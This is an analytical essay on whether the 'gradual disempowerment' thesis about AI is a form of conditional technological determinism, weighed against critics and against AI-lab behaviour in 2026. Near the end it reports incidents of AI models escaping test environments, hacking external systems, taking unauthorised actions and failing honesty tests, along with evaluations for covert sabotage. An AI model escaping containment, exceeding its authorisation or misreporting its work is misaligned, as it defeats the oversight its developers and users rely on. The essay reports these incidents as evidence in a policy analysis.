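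When Davidson tries to make the best case for the opposing view, he imagines a world with about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms adapting AI for customers, where people also come to believe that AI systems deserve resources of their own. The number of competitors therefore matters as well as how hard they compete. Claim 6 is more plausible with this many competitors than with two governments and three companies, though a concentration of power could also disempower most people.

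### What states need from citizens

Kulveit and colleagues make a parallel argument about states, which have depended on citizens for taxes, soldiers, police and officials. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that this dependence helped make governments more responsive. Suppose a government spends £100,000 on a child's education, which raises her lifetime earnings by £500,000. At a tax rate of 30%, it gets back £150,000. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to £200,000, the government gets back only £60,000. Voters may still want schools, but the government no longer has a financial reason to fund them.

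Rivalry between states could make this worse. Governments that rely on people for defence and administration may fall behind governments that rely on AI. The pressure that led Japan to educate its population could then lead a modern state to neglect its own. This premise applies to the international system over decades, which is the scale at which Dafoe's theory is most convincing.

The nearest existing comparison is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and needs little tax from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say that such states tend to depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) extends the argument and proposes that governments tax AI use before they lose the incentive to. But it overstates the evidence by saying that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman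 live in abject poverty. Most Saudis and Omanis do not, which shows that a state can provide for people it doesn't need to tax, though it may give them little political influence.

Norway is a more hopeful comparison. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a description of the best case as a richer, more unequal and more static Norway, where AI income benefits everyone as oil income does. Norway was already a democracy with strong unions when it found oil in 1969, and its voters could decide what to do with the money. If that explains why the oil income was shared so widely, the institutions a country has when AI arrives may matter more than the source of its revenue.

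States also need citizens for more than taxes. A ruler with unlimited oil money still needs soldiers who obey orders, officials who turn up for work, and a population that mostly follows the law. Kulveit and colleagues agree, and argue that AI could replace people in these roles too. An automated police force might not refuse to fire on a crowd, and surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it grew. Their argument therefore requires AI to take over security work as well as most paid labour, which is more than the comparison with oil suggests. The danger may also be greater than the comparison suggests, because no oil state has ever been able to do without human soldiers.

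Voters could still elect a government that taxed the owners of AI and paid everyone an income, so nobody would have to rely on the owners' generosity. But a government might ignore an election. Today citizens can respond with strikes, tax refusal and mass protest, and some soldiers may take their side. If AI had made all of these ineffective, election results would take effect only if officials chose to respect them. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* similarly argues that labour-replacing AI would weaken the incentives to care about people and entrench those who already have power. As with ownership, this argument applies more strongly to ordinary citizens than to heads of government, who would keep formal control of the state.

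### Culture that can spread without people

In their argument about culture, Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, practices and works of art as variants that spread or die out. Until now, all of these variants have needed human carriers, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community lost out to others. This competition protected people only weakly, since many harmful customs have lasted for centuries, but it limited how destructive a culture could become. If AI systems could create and pass on culture by themselves, an ideology could outlive the people it harmed.

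They give the small example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later AI systems. Other companies' models then behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because AI systems could reproduce it easily.

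Davidson agrees that cultural evolution would lose an important constraint, but thinks consumers would supply another. If people still had most of the money, they could pay for the culture they liked. Those who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly, and others would copy people who were flourishing. This works only if people can recognise what is good for them, and culture influences that judgement. A company whose AI systems produce most of what children watch has some power over what those children will want as adults. But humanity would lose control of its culture only if people also lost control of the companies.

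The premise is about populations over generations, so it can be true even if many individuals choose their reading carefully. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have new ways to make and share their art but remain marginal in the states where they live.

### How losses spread between systems

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state, the economy and culture cannot be relied on to correct each other, because relieving a problem in one can shift the burden to another. If AI took people's jobs, the government could support them, but citizens who used to fund the government would then depend on its payments, so they would have less influence over it when they needed it most. Companies that profited from AI could also spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades,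 to weaken the demand for regulation.

Economic and political losses can reinforce each other without growing out of control. Suppose each point of economic influence lost causes a political loss of a points, and each point of political influence lost causes a further economic loss of b points. If ab is less than 1, an initial economic loss of 10 points grows toward a total of 10/(1 − ab). That total is about 13 points if a and b are both 0.5, and about 53 if both are 0.9. If ab is 1 or more, the losses continue until no influence remains. Claim 5 requires only that a and b be above zero, so it can be true even if ab is too small for a runaway process. Nobody has measured a or b.

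Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also considers the argument too technologically deterministic. He objects that all of its feedback makes things worse, and expects people to interpret what is happening, form movements and fight back, perhaps before the most advanced AI arrives. In the example, a political movement that reduced *a* from 0.9 to 0.5 would cut the total loss from 53 points to about 18. Jedlička is right that the scenario has little room for successful opposition, but Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, protests and regulation, and argue that AI would make each of them less effective.

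Much then depends on when people respond. Davidson thinks a gradual process gives society time to understand and deal with the problem, with help from AI. But workers can strike effectively only while employers still need them, and if wages rise and then collapse, most people may see no reason to strike until it is too late. Their chances are better if the losses reach different professions at different times, because those affected early could warn others who still had some leverage.

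Kulveit complains in a follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, that readers often accept the economic argument but avoid its implications for states and culture. Some may, but there is also a good reason to concentrate on the economy. If Davidson is right that people would keep most of the wealth, they would have a strong means of defending their influence over states and culture, so the arguments about those areas are much more serious if he is wrong.

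Claim 6 adds that the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats this as a separate condition, which requires that people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Kulveit and colleagues think both could happen together, because people usually recover influence through strikes, votes and revolts, and AI would weaken all three. But competition alone can't make the loss permanent, because competition may end. The Tokugawa shoguns neglected their guns once they had defeated every rival. A government or company that won the contest over AI would no longer have to do whatever competition rewarded, and whether people regained any influence would depend on who or what controlled the winner.

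## Whether gradual disempowerment is a form of conditional determinism

If competition is what pushes people out of economies and governments, then restraining it should stop the process, and the argument is a conditional determinism. If the process would continue whatever anyone did, the argument is a hard determinism, and policy could only delay the result. Kulveit and colleagues use neither label, so classifying their argument requires comparing it with similar theories and closely reading what they write about prevention.

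### Five points of comparison

| | Heilbroner | Dafoe | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | New machines keep appearing and spreading, and public control over technology is weak | Groups compete hard for a long time, and new technology gives some of them an advantage | Firms and states compete, AI can do most human work, and nobody can make all the competitors hold back |
| Scale | The organisation of work in Western societies since about 1700 | Many groups over generations | Industries and states over years or decades, and finally all of humanity |
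| Mechanism | Owners or planners adopt whatever raises output or cuts costs | Selection, and imitation by groups that fear defeat | Selection, and the loss of the influence people had because institutions needed them |
| Room for control | Small while public agencies are weak | Large in the short run and in regulated markets, small in war | Considerable now, but shrinking as AI replaces people |
| Way out | Far greater public control over technology | Weaker competition, or rules that bind the competitors | Broad coordination while people still have the power to enforce it |

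The last column is partly a reconstruction, because Kulveit and colleagues describe incentives at length but don't list the conditions under which those incentives would operate.

Dafoe's theory is closer to gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues cite his 2015 article for the idea that competition limits large-scale outcomes even if everyone is "locally free to temporarily make non-competitive choices". They also cite *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by Dafoe, Morgan MacInnes and Ben Garfinkel, on how competition affects the way states treat their people. According to that article, a seemingly useful invention can leave people worse off if it makes unequal kinds of state more competitive. Gradual disempowerment is close to an application of this idea to AI, although Kulveit and colleagues cite both works only in their survey of related research, not as premises of their argument.

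The biggest difference from Heilbroner is the mechanism. Each technology Heilbroner discussed needed workers of some kind, and those workers have some bargaining power because the machines stop without them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI may eventually need almost no workers.

Firms and states competed throughout the twentieth century and still needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If the same competition starts to push people out once AI can replace them, the change in technology accounts for the difference. Bimber's objection that the condition, in this case competition, alone explains the outcome therefore doesn't succeed here.

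### Inevitable, permanent and "by default"

The passage that sounds most like hard determinism comes at the start of the paper. Kulveit and colleagues describe decision-makers under pressure to involve fewer people, and predict without qualification that "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." They also call the eventual loss "global and permanent" and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

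The prediction that competitors who resist will be displaced is compatible with a conditional reading, since it describes what happens to one competitor while the others carry on. If a rule bound every firm, there would be no unrestrained rivals to displace the ones that held back. Disempowerment could also be permanent once it happened without having been inevitable.

Elsewhere the paper often says that something will happen "by default", as when it discusses the flow of money away from workers. A default is what happens when nobody intervenes, so the phrase suggests that intervention could make a difference. The paper's many uses of "could" and "might" are weaker evidence of this view, because forecasters also hedge out of ordinary caution. The clearest evidence is the statement in the conclusion that it is "currently possible to intervene", which comes after a section on how to do so.

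Technology and Society's essay on AI and history finds the same combination in many warnings since 1945, including those about nuclear weapons and pesticides. The people who issued them described the danger in determinist terms and then called for forceful action against it. The description and the call to action seem inconsistent only if all determinism is hard. A doctor can say that an infection will kill a patient unless someone treats it, and then urge treatment, without contradiction.

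### The proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues sort their proposals into four groups, the first of which is measurement. They suggest that statisticians record AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money AI spends without supervision, and how complex laws are becoming, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them.

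The next group would limit AI's influence directly. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue progressively. The money could support people's incomes and subsidise their participation in important sectors. Public disapproval of AI systems that act with too much autonomy or too little accountability could also help.

But Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. Each one gives up some of the value that AI could produce, and the more it gives up, the more firms gain by evading it. Limits also work poorly if only some countries adopt them, because the most powerful economies might then be in the countries whose people have lost the most influence. Both problems come largely from competition. A firm that breaks the rule gains on rivals that obey it, and a cautious country loses out to less cautious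 ones. A levy that covers only some of the mills in a market has much the same problem.

Other proposals would make people more effective instead of holding AI back. They include faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting tools, and a requirement that AI systems produce work people can understand. People could also have AI delegates that argue for their interests and keep pace with automated institutions. A delegate could help even if no rival agreed to slow down, but someone who can't follow what it is doing can't easily tell whether it still represents them. Kulveit and colleagues are unsure whether more direct democracy would help, because it could leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture.

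Their last proposal is research into "ecosystem alignment", or how a whole society of people and AI systems could keep serving human interests. They describe this as fundamental research that draws on fields such as ecology and institutional economics, so the remedy still largely has to be worked out.

The proposals support a conditional reading. Binding international rules would remove part of the condition, while AI delegates would leave the competition in place and try to help people survive it. None would work automatically, and several depend on governments still responding to citizens.

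### A condition that the process helps to keep in place

In Heilbroner's account, technology can steer society when public control is weak, but it doesn't necessarily keep that control weak. He even expected new technology to bring more organisation and deliberate control. A society could therefore take a century to build the agencies it needed and still use them successfully.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the reverse. If people have influence largely because institutions need them, each step in the adoption of AI weakens the people who might have stopped the next one. Weak control is then an endogenous condition, meaning that it permits AI adoption and adoption helps to keep it in place. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the most brutal states and ideologies of the past depended on people and tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs, a last safeguard that AI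 could also remove.

A similar effect may occur in the market for AI tools. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) argues that companies have the most reason to build AI that assists workers when ordinary people still have plenty of money to spend. If automation put a critical number of people out of work, these tools could become too expensive compared with AI that replaces workers, and fewer companies would develop them.

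The selection model used earlier for steam engines can illustrate the threshold. Let p now be the share of institutions that have replaced most of their people with AI. In each round, the odds of adoption multiply by 1 + s, where

s = 0.10 − 0.15(1 − p).

The 0.10 is the advantage of doing without people. The other term is the penalty that people can impose on adopters through strikes, taxes, boycotts and licensing. It is almost 0.15 when hardly any institution has adopted AI, and it falls to zero when all of them have. The two terms cancel when p is one third. Adoption declines if it starts below that share and spreads to every institution if it starts above it. For example, if 30% of institutions have adopted AI at the start, the share falls to 10% after about 78 rounds, but if 40% have, it rises to 90% after about 68.

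The effect of an intervention therefore depends heavily on its timing. Suppose a new law raises the maximum cost from 0.15 to 0.18, which moves the threshold from 33% to about 44%. If the law passes when adoption is at 40%, adoption starts to fall, but at 50% the law only slows the rise. Stopping adoption at 80% would require a maximum cost of 0.50, because so few institutions would still depend on people. By contrast, a cost that stayed at 0.15 as AI spread would make s equal to −0.05 at every share, so a government could introduce it at 80% and still reverse the process. Heilbroner's remedy is closer to this fixed cost.

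These numbers are invented, and the illustration assumes that AI's advantage stays constant, that people's power declines in a straight line as adoption grows, that all institutions compete in a single market, and that people use all their power from the beginning. The last assumption makes it hard to explain how adoption could reach one third, because the first adopters would face nearly full resistance and would soon give up AI. For the threshold to matter, AI would have to spread for some time without much opposition. That could happen if early AI systems mostly helped workers, or if rising incomes hid the loss of influence, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. But nobody has shown that a real economy has such a threshold, and Kulveit and colleagues list the location of any tipping points as an open research question.

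### Jedlička's critique

Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the gradual disempowerment scenario unfolds too smoothly. In August 2026 he criticised both it and a related account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He credits both with bringing the economy, culture and politics into a debate that had mostly been about sudden takeovers. But he finds their use of social science superficial, and calls the scenarios "essentially technologically deterministic". This is partly a criticism of method, because the scenarios are built by projecting technical and economic trends into the future and taking people's present attitudes for granted.

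Jedlička objects that the scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback and leave out how people interpret events. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. People's reaction to AI will similarly depend on what they think it is doing to them, and they may organise long before the worst effects arrive. He expects conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and businesses depend on the technology, and movements of people who have lost work or autonomy. Many of those who lose out may be skilled professionals, who could be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

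He also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has strong traditions of labour protection and social security, which may help it absorb job losses. The Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy and public debate, while the United States relies more on voluntary rules. These differences can last, because early decisions are often hard to reverse. For example, Britain settled a dispute over the width of its railway tracks by law in 1846, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped the same width become standard in the United States.

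Jedlička builds on these points to develop the idea of a "social singularity", in which the expectation of very advanced AI changes politics so much that it redirects AI's development. This could happen before the expected technology exists. A convincing forecast of disempowerment might even lead people to prevent it.

The charge of determinism applies better to some versions of the gradual disempowerment argument than to others. Jedlička cites Dafoe's 2015 article when he defines determinism, but discusses only a strong version and a weaker one in which technology and society influence each other. He doesn't consider a version that holds only under stated conditions. If gradual disempowerment depends on competition and weak coordination, the possibility that people will restrain AI doesn't refute it.

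He is also wrong that Kulveit and colleagues ignore opposing forces, since they consider whether the economy, culture and the state could keep one another in check. They warn that state support could make citizens dependent, and that governments which regulate culture to protect people from harmful AI content would gain power over what citizens can say and learn. These examples show that a remedy can backfire, but not that it usually will, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how often.

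Changing a sign in the illustration expresses much of the disagreement. Suppose resistance grows as AI spreads, because more people have lost something, so that s = 0.10 − 0.15p. Adoption then moves to two thirds from any starting point and stays there. Jedlička has reason to expect opponents to become more numerous and more motivated as AI spreads, while Kulveit and colleagues have reason to expect each opponent to have less leverage. Both could be right, in which case a movement against AI might be largest when it had the least power.

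The historical record of such movements is mixed. Jedlička gives the examples of the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. He admits that the direct effects were often short-lived. The farm labourers probably did better than the Luddites, since Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose history he cites, concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. He also mentions the Writers Guild of America, whose 2023 strike won limits on the use of AI in film and television writing because the studios still needed writers.

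Anticipation can also make competition worse. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a new type of extremely powerful bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium. Technology and Society's essay treats the letter as a model for later warnings. The letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, although Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb. As Jedlička would expect, people reacted to a forecast before the technology existed, but they reacted by building the weapon they feared.

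Kulveit and colleagues partly address differences between countries when they warn about powerful economies with disempowered populations. But a powerful neighbour would deprive people in more cautious countries of influence only if those countries lost markets, security or independence, or copied the neighbour to avoid such losses. Differences between regimes also don't always protect people. A party that firmly controls AI may use it to depend less on the public, so China and the United States could reach a similar result by different routes.

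These replies don't refute Jedlička's point about timing. Serious unrest might come years before the police had AI systems that could prevent it, and neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Jedlička explains how strong the opposition would have to be at that stage. Jedlička accepts that the gradual scenario could continue for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupted it, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order.

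### The Mechanize founders' case for inevitability

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, defend a determinism that, at least at first, has no conditions. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) claim that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever it now chooses. They compare civilisation to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

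They apply this to AI using the example of cleaning. A worker with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a company could send a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms without any workers. They conclude that AI which replaces workers will outcompete AI which assists them, and that people can choose only whether to speed up its arrival. Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, they welcome full automation because they expect it to bring great wealth and medical advances.

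Much of their evidence, like Heilbroner's, is about simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. These cases are good evidence that an invention seldom depends on one inventor. But all six men worked in industrial countries with markets, patents and organised science, the conditions that Heilbroner thought made technology a major historical force. The cases can't show that the same inventions would have appeared without those conditions.

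The comparison between the Spanish and the Aztecs is better evidence, because their societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, which is about as close as history comes to repeating an experiment. Barnett and colleagues note that both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. But they chose these similarities after seeing the results, and one could also list differences. The Aztecs had no iron industry or ocean-going ships, and Mesoamericans used wheels on toys but not for transport.

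Drago's essay, a reply to theirs, gives much attention to societies that lacked the wheel. Historians often explain its absence by the lack of large draught animals, but Drago objects that people could have pushed carts themselves, and that the Incas loaded goods onto llamas without harnessing them to vehicles. Wheels may still have been of little use on steep or narrow paths. That explanation would fit the idea that people adopt whatever is efficient, but only if efficiency depends on local circumstances. Drago also mentions that large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states of their own, and suggests that they lacked the kind of competition that produces states. Dafoe's theory would predict this exception, which counts against a theory without conditions.

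Barnett and colleagues then consider technologies that governments have tried to stop. They think nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas could replace it, and regard nuclear weapons as the real test because they have no substitute. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though many more could build them, and South Africa dismantled the six it had made. Some countries without nuclear weapons rely on an ally's, so restraint is only part of the explanation. Still, the example shows that some countries can go without a technology even when it is impossible to abolish. Gradual disempowerment depends much more on how widely institutions replace people than on whether anyone invents the means to do so.

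Human cloning is a harder case for Barnett and colleagues, because scientists have so far held back from it. They answer that cloning would take decades or centuries to produce a competitive advantage, and conclude that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". This makes their claim conditional. It also presupposes rivals, since an advantage only pressures people to adopt a technology if they could lose to someone else who adopts it. Drago objects that the claim is unfalsifiable, because one can always say afterwards that a technology people gave up offered no decisive advantage. The objection is fair unless someone measures the advantage before knowing the outcome.

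He is less fair when he argues that people who truly thought their cause inevitable wouldn't need to work for it. Barnett and colleagues think the timing is still open, so they have a reason to hurry. His best counterexample is renewable energy. Governments and investors supported it for years while it was uncompetitive, and it can now compete with fossil fuels on cost. They changed which technology had the advantage without having to ban the dominant one first. The equivalent in the threshold illustration would be to reduce the 0.10 by developing AI that makes workers as productive as the systems that would replace them. Whether such AI is possible for most jobs is unknown, and the cleaning example gives one reason to doubt it.

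### A classification and the case against it

Gradual disempowerment is best classified as a conditional and scale-dependent determinism whose condition is partly produced by the process itself. Kulveit and colleagues predict that human influence will decline for as long as competitors gain by replacing people and nobody can restrain them all. They leave open which firms or countries go first and whether people end up rich or poor. The classification fits their argument about firms and rival states best. It fits their argument about culture less well, because they have no independent measure of which beliefs or works of art would outcompete others once AI systems could spread them.

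Calling this conditional determinism also requires stating a condition that *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves mostly implicit. Neither hard determinism nor a lack of determinism explains why the paper describes well-meant limits on AI as likely to fail in one country but says international coordination might succeed. A reader could reasonably find hard determinism in the paper by ignoring its remedies, or no determinism at all by noticing only the words "could" and "might".

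A critic could still argue that no stage of the process fits the classification. Before the threshold, people can stop the process by ordinary political means, so the outcome is open and Kulveit and colleagues are only warning of a risk. Once the threshold is crossed, people can no longer remove the condition, so the process is hard determinism in practice. On this view, the word "conditional" describes only the moment of crossing.

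The reply is that a condition can matter even if nobody can remove it. Deep-sea fish, for example, live only under great pressure, even though they can't change it. Even past the threshold, competition might end because one competitor won, or replacing people might stop being an advantage because AI proved unreliable. Before the threshold, the pressure to adopt AI already exists, but people can still resist it.

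The critic is right about the practical consequences, though. Heilbroner could recommend stronger public control without setting a deadline. If the condition is endogenous, Kulveit and colleagues' remedies must be adopted by a deadline that nobody knows how to calculate. If Jedlička is right that resistance will grow as AI spreads, and if the people resisting keep enough leverage to be effective, there may be no such deadline, and gradual disempowerment would be an ordinary case of Dafoe's theory.

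## Whether the conditions hold for AI today

The gradual disempowerment argument applies to the present only if firms and states compete intensely, those that delegate more to AI do better than those that delegate less, and nobody can change the rules for all of them. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. For example, companies could race to build AI that gives its users no advantage, or a law could remove a large advantage that AI gives its users.

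Competition over AI also happens at two levels. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, compete to build the most capable systems. The banks, hospitals and ministries that use those systems compete over other things, or hardly compete at all. Most of the news in 2026 was about developers, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about the organizations that use AI. The race between developers matters to their argument because it makes AI cheaper and more capable for everyone else. Like other firms, developers can also hand their own work over to AI.

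### A promise to pause that depends on the lead

Anthropic has had a written safety policy since 2023, and earlier versions committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped this commitment. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin as saying that the new version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop".

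Suppose two companies adopt such a rule, and each counts a lead of six months as significant. If they are three months apart, neither will pause, even if both think the next model is dangerous and would rather stop. If one is eight months ahead, it can pause, but only for two months unless the other also stops. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Companies following this rule would therefore seldom pause.

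A report on pausing AI, summarised by Fudan University, gives the usual reason for making restraint conditional, which is that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims. The report therefore proposed that well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop together, under the same conditions and with effective verification.

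This is close to Dafoe's claim that competition forces people to adopt technologies, but here a competitor has written the claim into its own policy. The policy is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders felt this pressure, but weaker evidence that they were right about what would happen to a company that resisted. People can overestimate a threat from rivals as easily as they can overestimate a weapon.

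### Restraint from August to November 2026

Six months later, the same companies had paused some of their training. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic then disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that included unauthorised actions by its Claude Mythos 5 model, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

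OpenAI paused training again in September, after a model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. Training resumed on October 1, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, after the model failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*).

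Amodei (2026), meanwhile, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. In November, Anthropic postponed training its next model from that month to January.

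These episodes are stronger evidence against the pressure of competition if the companies gave up a lot by holding back, kept holding back, and would have done so even if their rivals had not.

Some of these measures probably did require sacrifices. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up almost half of its lead. Mathur reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture also each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for outside evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's $1 billion is a lot of money for evaluation, but it is about one five-hundredth of the $500 billion in computing deals on Calvin's list.

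The cancelled release is harder to count as a sacrifice. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done. Business customers would not want such a model either. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the market rewards companies for keeping AI under control, a company that cared only about profit would probably have made the same decision.

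None of the completed pauses lasted long. OpenAI's second pause took 11 days. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped its predecessor, and only days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. OpenAI claimed that Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. The companies were clearly still competing, though the timing doesn't prove that OpenAI hurried because of Anthropic.

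One change outlasted the pauses. OpenAI resumed training with internet access cut off, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* says that the company intends to keep it off until it has adequate safeguards. OpenAI had earlier set its own agents to look for ways out of the training environment, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection. A pause delays the next model once, while a lasting restriction may slow every later one, much as a levy on the steam engine would slow its spread in every round. If the restriction makes training slower or the models less useful, it is a better test of restraint than the pauses were.

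The restraint in August and September was not independent of rivals. Both companies had had similar incidents within a few weeks of each other, so each could expect the other to be busy repairing its defences. Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence of independent restraint, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and described the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral.

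Even so, the delay fits the February rule. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September that Anthropic was winning the race and beating OpenAI at its own game. A company in front can delay a release by six weeks without losing its lead. Calvin also lists a comment Anthropic made after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". A stronger test would be a company that had fallen behind, had suffered no incident, and still held back a model that customers wanted to buy.

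### Whether companies can compete on restraint

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks competition can also push companies towards caution. He says that when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and says customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

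In Dafoe's terms, caution is the winning trait in this contest. That is plausible when laboratories compete for the few hundred researchers they all want to hire. But the evidence is the recollection of an executive whose company benefits from the story, and thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they want Anthropic to hire them. Amodei still calls the race to the bottom very real and wants legislation, and he doesn't claim that the race to the top is enough.

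Giving evaluators access is the clearest case of one company matching another. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

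OpenAI followed on November 16 by signing agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to check whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) welcomes the arrangement but complains that it falls short of Altman's pledge, because the assessors get the access each evaluation needs rather than an employee's general access. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

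So a voluntary commitment by one company spread to its main rival within about two months, but in a weaker form. Competition helps to explain both the spread and the weakening. OpenAI had reason not to look less careful than Anthropic, but both companies had also sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets to rivals.

### Whether delegating to AI wins

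Competition between AI developers would do little to displace people from banks and ministries if using AI gave those institutions no advantage. The spread of AI does not prove that it gives them one, since a practice can also spread because people expect it to help or because everyone else is doing it.

The US Census Bureau regularly surveys firms about their use of AI. The share of firms using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, measured with the same survey question, in figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. In the selection model used earlier for steam engines, the odds of use grew by about 3.2% a month. If that rate continued, half of all firms would use AI after another three years and four months.

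But the survey can't show why the odds are growing. It also counts a firm as using AI whether it drafts its letters with a chatbot or has replaced its accounts department, though only the second change makes a firm less dependent on people.

To look for selection, we need to separate two ways in which AI can gain ground. Let wᵢ be firm i's share of a market, and let xᵢ be 1 if the firm uses AI and 0 if it doesn't. The share of the market that belongs to AI users is then Σwᵢxᵢ, and its change over a year is

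Δ(Σwᵢxᵢ) = Σwᵢ Δxᵢ + Σxᵢ′ Δwᵢ,

where xᵢ′ is the value at the end of the year. The first sum measures firms that switch to AI, and the second measures users that grow at the expense of others. For example, take 100 firms of equal size, 20 of which use AI. During the year 4 more firms start using it and keep their 1% of the market each, while the original 20 grow from 20% of the market to 21%. The users' share rises by 5 percentage points, 4 from switching and 1 from growth. A survey that only asks firms whether they use AI would find the switching and miss the growth.

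The switching may still result from competition, since owners often adapt before a rival ruins them. But if the threat is real, users should outgrow non-users in at least one industry, and the second sum should be above zero there. If that happens in no industry, the firms that switch are acting on a belief about competition that growth rates haven't confirmed.

Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson looked for this kind of growth in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (2024). They used employees' CVs to estimate how much each US firm invested in AI, and found that firms that invested more grew faster in sales, employment and market value. To reduce the risk that successful firms simply had more money for AI, they also compared firms by their links with universities that trained AI specialists, and found the same result. The growth was mostly among larger firms, and industries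 that invested more in AI became more concentrated.

These are signs of selection in favour of AI but not against people, because the growing firms also employed more people. The study covers the 2010s, when firms mostly used AI to make predictions from data and hired specialists to build it. AI agents that do employees' jobs might reduce employment instead. The study therefore supports only part of the condition, and only for an older technology.

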